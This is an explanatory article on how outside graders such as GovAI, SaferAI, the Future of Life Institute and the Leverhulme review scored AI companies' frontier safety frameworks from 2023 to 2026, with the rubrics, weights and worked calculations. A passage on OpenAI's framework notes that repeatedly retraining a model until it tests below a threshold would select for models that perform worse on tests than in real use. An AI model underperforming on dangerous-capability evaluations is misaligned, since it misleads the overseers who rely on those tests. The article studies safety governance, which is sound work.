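# How AI companies' frontier safety frameworks scored when outsiders graded them

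## What is a frontier safety framework, and why grade one?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will keep the catastrophic risks of its most capable models at an acceptable level. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first framework that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily and each wrote its own, so no two are alike. Since 2023 several outside groups have compared and graded them.

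In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) count a risk as catastrophic if it could result in at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs to society, though they acknowledge that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure and uses the term in its plain sense, for things like "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

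"Acceptable" is even vaguer, because there is no universal standard and each developer decides for itself what it means. Graders use the term *risk tolerance* for the most risk a company says it will accept. Ideally, a company would state this as a probability and a severity. A made-up example is a chance below one in a million per year of an accident that kills a thousand people.

### The four usual parts

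Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) find four parts in a typical framework. General risk-management standards such as ISO 31000 have the same four.

Risk identification means spelling out how a model could lead to a catastrophe. Most companies look at cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and help with biological weapons. For each, a company usually sets a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards.

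Risk assessment is mostly testing. The company describes which evaluations it will run, how often, and what results would mean that a model has reached a threshold or is getting close. It also has to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, since weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. Graders use the term *key risk indicator* for a measurable sign of how large a risk is. A model's score on questions about handling pathogens could be one.

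Under risk mitigation, the company lists the safeguards for each threshold. Graders sort these into containment measures (security against theft of the model), deployment measures (safeguards against misuse by users) and assurance measures (evidence that the model itself will not act harmfully). A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the success rate of attempts to bypass a filter.

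Risk governance covers who checks that staff follow the framework, what outsiders get to see, and how the company can change the text.

The if-then commitment ties the parts together. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a named safeguard must be in place. Anthropic's current policy has one such commitment for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include access controls, security measures, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the safeguards, and classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

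Companies do run into these thresholds in practice. The top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is "Critical", and a model at that level needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities. It based this on internal tests from the preceding days and on expert judgement. So whether the "if" in an if-then commitment has been met can depend on a judgement call under uncertainty, even where the threshold looks precise on paper.

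Graders also look for two kinds of wording that weaken the "then". *Discretionary language* is wording such as "may" or "as appropriate" that leaves a company free not to act. Under xAI (2026), for example, the company "may" temporarily shut a system down if it determines that leaving it running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk". A *marginal-risk clause* lets a company judge its risk, or relax its safeguards, relative to what competitors have released. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one. When deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, Google DeepMind considers what other publicly available models can do and how well protected they are, reasoning that another capable model adds little risk if similar ones are already available with few safeguards.

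### Versions from 2023 to 2026

Companies revise these documents often, and a grade applies only to the version graded. METR's December 2025 description covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. It then issued four smaller revisions in under five months. OpenAI has changed its main text much more slowly, with sixteen months between its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and version 2. In 2026 it added a separate document, OpenAI (2026), to deal with legal requirements.

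Meta replaced its first framework (Meta, 2025) after fourteen months, announcing the new one in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The first framework covered chemical, biological and cyber risks. The new one adds loss of control, which roughly means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

xAI's first version (2025) was a draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development". The company planned to update it within three months, but the next version in the table (xAI, 2025) is dated more than six months after the draft.

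| Company | First framework | Revisions in 2024 and 2025 | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0, September 19, 2023 | 2.0, October 15, 2024; 2.1, March 31, 2025; 2.2, May 14, 2025 | 3.0, February 24; 3.1, April 2; 3.2, April 29; 3.3, May 26; 3.4, July 8 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 18, 2023 | Version 2, April 15, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 28 (a companion document) |
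| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0, May 17, 2024 | 2.0, February 4, 2025; 3.0, September 22, 2025 | 3.1, April 17 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1 in the archive copy), February 3, 2025 | | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (version 2), April 8 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft), February 10, 2025 (date in the file name) | Risk Management Framework, August 20, 2025; Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, December 30, 2025 | New version of the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 30 |

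### The Seoul commitments

The dates cluster in February 2025 because companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had promised to publish a safety framework before that month's AI summit in Paris. Sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories also promised to define thresholds for severe risk with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking their work. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, G42 and Naver. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, listed six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other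 two, IBM and Samsung, had each published something, but IBM's text summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's dealt with AI that runs on devices.

Besides publishing a framework, companies promised to act if they lacked effective safeguards for a dangerous model, for instance by restricting further development and deployment. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, called this a key requirement of the Seoul commitments in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. It added that every existing framework had such a provision, though only a handful existed at that point. In 2025, METR went through all twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA had them for development only, and Cohere had neither.

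### From voluntary promise to legal duty

The wording of these documents now has legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. On a plain reading, a company therefore breaks the law if it breaks a promise in its own framework, but not if it fails to do something the framework says it "may" do. In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU AI Act, commit to defining measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The companies' frameworks served as a foundation for both the Californian and the European rules, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The grades are harder to interpret because the document with legal force may not be a company's best-known one. Anthropic handles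 statutory requirements in separate compliance frameworks and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, while xAI (2025) put its statement of compliance with the Californian law in its main framework.

### Why grade them?

A description of a framework records which provisions it contains. METR, for example, finds accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks. A grade is a judgement of how good something is against a stated standard. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an expert panel gave xAI a failing grade for its safety work as a whole.

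METR deliberately describes the frameworks without grading them, and says that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance. Alaga and colleagues went further and proposed a *rubric*, a fixed set of criteria with a scale for grading a framework against each one. They also explained why frameworks should be graded.

The most obvious reason to grade a framework is to find its gaps. Nobody has much experience of keeping the risks of very capable AI acceptable with high confidence, so early frameworks will almost certainly have serious shortcomings, which a grader can point out as a peer reviewer would in a scientific paper. Anthropic has more or less conceded the need for outside review. In its current policy, it writes that one actor's view of good risk assessment and mitigation "may be very different from another's", and suggests that standards bodies or auditors could review companies'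 safety arguments until governments do.

Grades can also inform the public. The frameworks are technical, and most people can't tell a strong one from a weak one. Without an outside check, a company can claim that its framework is better than it is, which Alaga and colleagues call safety washing.

Regulators also need practice at judging frameworks. If a law prescribes what a framework must contain, an official has to check whether the company has implemented it. But if the law only says that risk must stay acceptable, the official has to judge whether the company's own framework achieves that, which seems to me much harder. Alaga and colleagues argued in 2024 that these skills would take time to build, so regulators should start early. Their argument is less hypothetical now that the Californian law is in place.

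The most ambitious reason to grade frameworks is to put reputational pressure on companies. Many AI companies want people to see them as responsible, so a poor grade might push a company to improve its framework, and competition for the best grade might set off a "race to the top". This was a prediction by Alaga and colleagues, and its weak point is that a company can improve a document without changing what it does. Their rubric partly allows for that, because graders also judge how likely the company is to comply. They think the pressure should be strongest when the grades are public and people regard the grading as legitimate.

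## How do the rubrics turn a document into a score?

### Letter grades on seven criteria

Graders using the rubric by Alaga and colleagues assess a framework on seven criteria, divided into three groups. The effectiveness criteria cover whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, the adherence criteria cover whether the company will follow it, and the assurance criteria cover whether outsiders can check either of those things. These groups correspond roughly to the three outcomes that companies signed up to in Seoul. Because criteria such as "robustness" are abstract, each comes with a few more concrete indicators to look for.

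| Group | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways from the framework to acceptable risk; empirical evidence for them; expert agreement |
| | Robustness | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; the company's competence; resources |
| | Compliance | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
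| | Empowerment | Staff's access to resources; their autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| | External scrutiny | Expert review; audits of how the company implements the framework |

A high grade for credibility is probably the hardest to earn. The grader needs good reasons to think the company's choice of threats, thresholds, tests and safeguards would keep risks acceptable, and following industry practice isn't enough. Alaga and colleagues even allow that the ideal framework might be closer to one under which a company trains no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

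An ambitious promise can raise one grade and lower another. If a company commits to a safeguard that would work but that nobody has built yet, its framework gains on credibility and loses on feasibility. When judging feasibility, graders consider whether the necessary science exists and whether anyone has done it before.

The grades run from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), including an E. Graders weigh how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the effort matches the stakes. A C, for instance, means that the framework satisfies the core of the criterion, has notable areas for improvement, and shows slightly less effort than the stakes require. Taken literally, the part about stakes means that a framework could drop a grade because the company's models had become more dangerous, even if its text hadn't changed.

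Alaga and colleagues recommend that graders report all seven grades and don't boil them down to one. A framework with an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else would deserve no praise, they point out, yet its plain average would land between a B and a C. For people who want a single number anyway, they suggest in a footnote that it might help to multiply the three groups:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

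Multiplying the group scores keeps a transparent but useless framework from scoring well, since a zero in any group makes the whole product zero. However, the weights can't change the ranking, because they multiply every company's result by the same constant. To make one group count for more than another, a grader would have to use the weights as exponents.

Alaga and colleagues describe three ways to grade a framework. In a survey, which needs the fewest resources, independent experts, preferably more than twenty, grade each criterion, and the organisers report the average, the spread and the experts' reasons. A Delphi study starts with the same survey, but the participants then see an anonymous summary of each other's reasons, meet in a workshop and can revise their grades. This takes longer, and participants may defer to the best-known expert instead of the best argument. In an audit,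 the graders see confidential documents and interview staff. An audit suits criteria like compliance and empowerment, which are hard for outsiders to judge from a published text, but it only works if the company cooperates.

The paper opens with a table of grades for five hypothetical frameworks. Only four companies had published a real one at that point. One of the hypothetical frameworks gets an A for transparency and a D for credibility, but these grades only illustrate the format.

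### Nine criteria without grades

Earlier in 2024, Titus had proposed a simpler list of nine criteria in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. A framework should:

- cover the full breadth of catastrophic risks, including unknown ones
- state the company's acceptable risk as a likelihood and a severity
- define its thresholds, with numbers where possible
- describe its tests in detail
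- commit to safeguards in advance
- choose safeguards that would really work
- back them with governance
- provide for regular updates
- make most test results public

Titus distinguishes between whether a company has named its safeguards and whether they would be effective, and calls their effectiveness perhaps the most important and difficult thing to evaluate. Titus assesses the first frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI in prose, without a scale, so the reader learns where each falls short but not by how much.

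### SaferAI's 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) classes both of these as criteria published without being applied, although Titus does apply the criteria in discussion, without giving scores. The paper's own grading, the SaferAI assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI, scores each of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria and gives a reason for each of the 780 scores.

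Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from a risk-management framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to frontier AI. Three of the six people who wrote the SaferAI assessment, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, also worked on the 2025 paper. Stelling and colleagues call the result an aspirational benchmark, not a description of current or achievable practice in the AI industry. A score of 50% is therefore not comparable to 50% on a school test, where teachers expect well-prepared students to get most of the marks.

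The graders read only the frameworks. In a 2022 research paper, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, in which testers search a model for dangers that nobody has listed beforehand. Its framework doesn't mention the practice, and Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from the outside whether Anthropic still did it, so they gave Anthropic 0% for it. They graded version 2.2 of the framework because version 3 came out after they had finished grading.

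The criteria fall into four dimensions that roughly match the usual parts of a framework: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total score, though they contain nine, fifteen, twenty-one and twenty criteria respectively. Within each dimension, SaferAI set further weights for the criteria based on how important it thought each one was. Multiplying the weights together gives each criterion's share of the total score, and these shares vary widely. Covering the main risks in the literature makes up 5% of the total, while a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports makes up less than 0.2%.

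For each criterion, there is a checklist of things the framework should contain. The grader compares the text with the checklist and picks one of seven scores:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The company doesn't mention the matter at all |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the matter, with almost no detail |
| 25% | It addresses the matter partially, with sparse detail |
| 50% | It addresses the matter moderately, with important gaps |
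| 75% | It addresses the matter well, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It addresses the matter excellently and comprehensively |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues wanted to separate a company that ignores a subject from one that at least mentions it. Only one of their 780 scores is 100%, which Anthropic got for how often it promises to evaluate its models.

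Discretionary language lowers a score. A company that writes "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes "we will" take it, even if both do the same thing in practice. Stelling and colleagues reason that one function of a framework is to settle practices before a risk materialises, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine them, and that discretionary language leaves those practices largely undecided. They also accept outside audits as a route to accountability, and some criteria give credit for them.

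In a few places a company can meet the same goal in different ways, and the graders use the higher score. For example, the score for security against theft of the model is normally a weighted average of how precisely the company defines its security measures (60%) and how well it shows that they suffice (40%). If the company has a strong process for outsiders to verify the measures, the score for that process can replace the average. Amazon scored 90% and 50% on the usual two criteria, which gives 74%, and its 0% for outside verification did not lower that. Safeguards against misuse are scored the same way. Outside verification did not beat the average for any of the twelve companies in either area, so this alternative has not yet changed a score.

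One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and another scored risk governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, checking that the reasons were sound and that similar passages in different frameworks got similar marks. The team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. If a company changed its framework during this process, the team rescored the affected criteria. The team reviewed more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions.

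### From one sentence to Amazon's 18%

One criterion under risk identification is whether outsiders validate the company's risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI capability could lead to real harm. According to the checklist, independent experts should review the models and be accountable for the opinions they give. Without such a review, the company should explain why its own expertise is enough.

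Only one sentence in Amazon's framework is relevant, and it is about threat modelling. In it, Amazon commits to partnering with governments, domain experts and other companies to understand threats better and keep its thresholds and tests up to date. The grader gave it 25%. Outsiders contribute something, but Amazon doesn't commit to having them check the finished models. To score higher, Amazon would have to explain how outsiders validate the models and, ideally, say who they are.

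The same sentence also appears under another criterion, whether the company has published a risk model for every risk it covers. There it helped Amazon to only 10%, because the grader read it as being about which threats to consider, not the steps that lead to harm. Another passage, in which Amazon calls its red teamers "critical in surfacing early insights", appears under three criteria. It earned 10% as a hint that Amazon's own testers might discover unknown risks and 10% as a hint that outside testers might. It earned nothing on whether Amazon feeds discoveries back into its risk models, because Amazon doesn't mention doing so. The graders score a passage according to what it commits the company to under each criterion, so the same passage can earn different scores.

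The 25% then has to travel up through several averages. Outside validation counts for 20% of the score for risk modelling. Publishing risk models counts for 40%, and so does the method behind them:

0.2 × 25% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 3.75% = 10.5%

Risk modelling in turn counts for 40% of risk identification. Classifying known risks also counts for 40%, and looking for unknown risks for 20%. Amazon scored 12.5% and 10% on those:

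0.4 × 10.5% + 0.4 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 11.2%

Stelling and colleagues report this as 11%. Amazon scored 16%, 23% and 21% in the other three dimensions, and the average of all four scores is 17.75%, which rounds to 18%.

Multiplying the weights first is quicker. Outside validation makes up 2% of the whole assessment, so Amazon's 25% for it contributes half a percentage point to its overall score of 18%. A grade of 50% would have added another half point.

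One disagreement like this barely changes a company's total, but it can affect close rankings. Anthropic's four dimension scores are 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average to 34.25%, while OpenAI's average to 33.25%. Two such disagreements would be enough to close this one-point gap.

The table below shows the calculation for all nine criteria of risk identification. The last two columns show the best score any company got and which company got it.

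| Criterion | Share of total score | Amazon | Best score | Company with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main known risks | 5.0% | 25% | 75% | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Justifies leaving risks out | 5.0% | 0% | 50% | OpenAI |
| Looks for unknown risks internally | 3.5% | 10% | 10% | Amazon, G42, NVIDIA |
| Has outsiders look for unknown risks | 1.5% | 10% | 10% | Amazon |
| Publishes risk models for all risks | 4.0% | 10% | 50% | Meta, xAI |
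| Defines its risk-modelling method | 2.8% | 0% | 50% | Meta |
| Feeds red-teaming findings into risk models | 0.6% | 0% | 10% | NVIDIA |
| Prioritises severe and probable risks | 0.6% | 25% | 75% | Cohere |
| Has outsiders validate its risk models | 2.0% | 25% | 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |

### The peer ceiling

The best scores in the table are the raw material for what Stelling and colleagues call the *peer ceiling*. They imagine a framework that copies the best-scoring provision from any company on every one of the 65 criteria, and then they grade it with the usual weights. In risk identification, this imaginary framework gets 11.7 of the 25 available percentage points, compared with Amazon's 2.8. That makes 47% for the dimension. Its scores in the others are 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, 54% for risk treatment and 75% for risk governance:

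(47% + 39% + 54% + 75%) ÷ 4 = 53.75%

That rounds to the 54% that Stelling and colleagues report. The column beside it in their full results table, called "Best in Class", has a total of 34%. This is Anthropic's total, the highest of any real company.

The imaginary framework includes provisions from both high- and low-scoring companies. For example, it uses Cohere's provision on prioritising risks because no company scored higher in that area, even though Cohere came last overall with 8%.

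"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a company could score above 54% by writing something better than its peers have, and the ceiling would then rise. The ceiling is useful because it's based on what companies have already published. A company can object that a criterion borrowed from nuclear power is unrealistic for AI, but that objection is harder to make about a competitor's published commitment. Still, publishing a commitment doesn't prove that a company can keep it, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a practice that works for one company may not work for another.

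The figure probably also slightly overstates what companies have written. It uses the highest of twelve judgements on each criterion, so marks that were too generous are likely to be counted, while marks that were too harsh tend to be left out.

### A panel that sets its own weights

SaferAI sets the weights before reading the documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lets experts decide for themselves how to weigh the evidence after they have seen it.

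The institute's staff gathered information on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted it into grading sheets covering six domains and 37 indicators. For each indicator, they explained why it matters and listed what they had found about each company. They also summarised relevant laws in Europe, China and several American states, but only as background.

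The panel has seven members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each gives letter grades only in the domains that fit their expertise. The sheet lists four indicators under "Safety Frameworks", but each reviewer gives a company a single grade for the whole domain, so one reviewer can base it mostly on governance while another gives governance little weight.

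The Future of Life Institute converts reviewers' letter grades into numbers on the American scale, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores, so a company's framework accounts for one sixth of its overall grade.

The institute seems to round down when it turns overall averages back into letters. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) even though its 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7). xAI failed with 0.65, just short of the 0.7 that a D- requires.

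Of the options that Alaga and colleagues proposed, the Future of Life Institute's method is closest to the survey, since it averages letter grades from independent experts. But the survey is small, and one letter for a whole framework is the kind of summary they advised against. The grades are also much harder to retrace than SaferAI's scores. SaferAI publishes its marks and weights, so anyone can recalculate Amazon's 18% and see how it changes if they adjust a weight they disagree with. The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether an average of C means that all the reviewers thought a framework mediocre or that some thought it good and others poor.

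The panel's freedom also means that a company can get a passing grade for its safety framework without having published one. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each got a D- in this domain. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, not their own leadership on safety. SaferAI would have had nothing to score for either company.

The four indicators in the domain are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They match SaferAI's four dimensions because the Future of Life Institute took them from SaferAI. SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence behind its own assessment, and the institute drew on that evidence for its grading sheets. The institute's reviewers did all the scoring, without SaferAI's involvement. The two gradings are thus separate judgements that rest partly on the same evidence, so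 agreement between them about a company is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were fully independent. They also don't always concern the same text. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had reached version 3.3 by the time the institute stopped collecting evidence.

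## How did the first frameworks score in 2023 and 2024?

The first outside grading appeared before most companies had a framework. On October 27, 2023, a few days before its AI summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published guidance listing 42 safety practices for frontier AI developers. At the government's request, six companies published statements of their safety policies the same day. Only Anthropic had a framework by then, so graders in 2023 mostly read policy statements.

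### Six company statements and 42 practices

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the statements with the guidance within days. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published the review on October 31. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two people assigned and checked each score. A company got 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. An A required 90%, a B 80%, and so on down to an F for anything below 50%.

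| Company | Score | Grade | Did well on | Lost points on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Responsible capability scaling | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Most areas, including a dedicated team that vets requests to use data | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Security | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Safety research | Responsible capability scaling |
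| Amazon | 58% | E | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Safety research | Security of model weights, prevention of misuse |

No company scored more than 82% in the review. Its main finding presents this as the share of practices met, but a "maybe" also earned half credit. Anthropic's 82% corresponds to 69 of 84 possible points, which it could have earned by clearly meeting as few as 27 of the 42 practices or as many as 34. A company with only maybes would have scored 50%, slightly more than Meta.

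Calling the 42 practices "best practice" also slightly overstated their status. When the UK Government announced the companies' statements in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, it cautioned that best practices "have not yet been established for frontier AI development" and offered the guidance as a contribution to the discussion at the summit.

All six companies met the recommendation to do research to advance AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected this was because the wording was so broad, and suggested that the government tighten it. No company met the recommendation to let outsiders assess its training data and to share information from its data audits. None met the recommendation to prepare for worst-case misuse, for example by being able to withdraw a model quickly or return to an earlier version. None did particularly well on sharing information with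 governments either.

Of the review's nine categories, "responsible capability scaling" was the closest to what this reference calls a framework. Anthropic did best in it because it had published its policy a month earlier. Google DeepMind wrote that it was still preparing its approach. OpenAI had announced a team to write a policy but hadn't decided whether the policy would include thresholds fixed in advance or preparations for a pause, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. The review therefore mostly showed which companies had a framework and provided little information about how good the frameworks were.

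Some scores also depended on how a company answered. Anthropic lost points on training data because it seemed to have read the government's question as covering only users' data. Amazon's statement was short and didn't mention model cards, the documents developers use to describe a model and its limits. Both companies may have been doing more than they wrote down.

Meta's score is harder to attribute to a careless answer. Meta releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them. The guidance acknowledged that this allows more public scrutiny, but also that it prevents a developer from using many of the usual methods against misuse, such as withdrawing a model after release. Meta therefore lost points for deliberately releasing its models this way, and a better-written statement would not have recovered most of those points.

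The government had asked seven companies for their policies, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's commentary *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). The Leverhulme review did not score the seventh, Inflection.

### Anthropic's policy in closer detail

In March 2024, *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked only at the first version of Anthropic's policy and only at the part of the British guidance on responsible scaling. That part contains 27 specific recommendations. Four researchers each picked six that they thought essential, meaning that a policy without them would fail to reduce catastrophic risks significantly. They kept the eight that at least two of them had picked and merged two about thresholds, which left seven.

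They gave no marks, so the verdicts in this table are only a rough sorting of their comments.

| Recommendation | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks rigorously | Largely met | Anthropic combined tests of current abilities with forecasts of future ones |
| Monitor models during development and after release | Partly met | It tested models regularly during training, but after release it relied on automated detection |
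| Define risk thresholds and make them precise | Partly met | Thresholds existed, but experts could easily disagree about whether a model had reached them |
| Proceed only if safeguards are in place | Largely met | Anthropic committed to this, though some safeguards lacked detail |
| Tell the government when a model reaches a threshold | Absent | Anthropic made no such commitment |
| Prepare to pause training or reduce access | Met | Anthropic committed to planning for a pause in advance |
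| Let outsiders verify that the company follows its policy | Mostly absent | External audits would start only at the highest safety level it had outlined |

Most of their criticism was about the thresholds. At the time, Anthropic's tentative threshold for misuse at AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) was that AI had become the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tried to quantify this using a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which put the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster that kills more than 1,000 people, without any help from AI, above 1%. If AI has to match that risk to count as the primary source, it would have to add more than 1% per year before the stricter safeguards became mandatory.

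Other industries tolerate much less risk. In a survey of safety standards, the most permissive allowed a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident with at least 1,000 deaths, and the strictest, for hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic, allowed one in ten billion. Anthropic's threshold would then be at least a hundred times more permissive than the most permissive standard. This comparison depends on a single estimate of a very uncertain baseline, but that uncertainty is also part of the objection, because a company whose threshold is relative to a baseline can choose whichever estimate suits it.

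The baseline can also change. If biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% per year, the AI risk could rise to 10% before a model reached ASL-4. If the non-AI risk fell far enough, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming more dangerous.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively proposed absolute numbers instead. The ASL-4 threshold would fall within the range that other industries treat as the maximum, and the ASL-3 threshold would be a hundred times lower. For example, a company that chose one in 10,000 per year for ASL-4 would have to use one in a million for ASL-3. These numbers apply to a model's risk before safeguards, so a company whose model exceeded one would have to add protections, but not necessarily abandon the model. They conceded that such low probabilities are hard to measure and recommended that companies also use qualitative thresholds. They also thought a government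 or industry body should eventually set the numbers.

They found only one relevant passage about governments in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic wrote that it could imagine loosening its own restrictions if a reckless developer, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe, and that it would consult governments first. The passage doesn't oblige Anthropic to tell governments that one of its own models has become dangerous.

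Anthropic planned to work with outside experts on tests for ASL-3, but its policy committed to having auditors check test results only at higher levels. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted audits to start at ASL-3, because a model at that level would by definition substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

### OpenAI's framework next to Anthropic's

By then, graders had a second framework to compare, the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* listed five ways it improved on Anthropic's policy and ten things OpenAI should still fix. SaferAI gave no scores and sent the assessment to OpenAI for feedback.

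One improvement was that OpenAI aimed to test a model more often, each time the effective computing power behind it doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase. SaferAI pointed to research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. An ability that changes the risk could therefore plausibly emerge over a threefold increase or less, and a company that tests at every fourfold increase would notice it too late.

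SaferAI also liked that OpenAI planned to look for unknown risks and to forecast how risks grow as models get larger. With a good forecast, a company could avoid training a dangerous model. The remaining improvements were organisational. The board could overrule the chief executive, and OpenAI planned safety drills and a dedicated team to oversee the technical work.

Anthropic's policy was better than OpenAI's in at least two respects. Anthropic had committed to publishing test results where possible, and SaferAI suggested that OpenAI make a similar commitment as a minimum. Anthropic also tested its models every three months. Repeated testing matters because a model can become more dangerous after its developer has finished testing it, as people keep finding better ways to prompt it, train it further or connect it to tools.

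One of SaferAI's ten suggestions was that OpenAI explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold during training. OpenAI might go back to the last saved copy of the model, change the training data a little and continue training until the model tested below the threshold. But this would probably happen late in training, so the model's underlying abilities might hardly change. Repeating the procedure would also select for models that do worse on the test than in actual use. SaferAI thought the most promising alternative was to forecast dangerous abilities before the final training run.

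### SaferAI's ratings out of five

On October 2, 2024, SaferAI published its first ratings of companies' risk management, on a scale from 0 (non-existent) to 5. SaferAI called risk management "strong" only if it scored above 4. None of the six companies scored that high, according to Chow's (2024) Time article, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

| Company | Rating |
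|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moderate (2.2) |
| Google DeepMind | Weak |
| OpenAI | Weak |
| Meta | Very weak |
| Mistral AI | Very weak |
| xAI | Very weak (0) |

The ratings covered risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. Companies did worst on risk tolerance because none had stated a numerical one. SaferAI left out internal governance because it influences everything else and might be counted twice. As a result, OpenAI got no direct credit for the board powers and safety drills that SaferAI had praised earlier.

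SaferAI based its ratings on companies' public documents, including what they had published about red teaming. Frameworks alone wouldn't have been enough, because Meta, Mistral and xAI hadn't published any. The later assessment by Stelling and colleagues covers only frameworks and uses a different method, so its percentages aren't comparable to SaferAI's ratings.

xAI's zero is a score for silence. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that xAI had published almost nothing about risk management, and he hoped that it would do so within six months. It published a draft framework four months later. The ratings also came too early for the second version of Anthropic's policy, which appeared on October 15.

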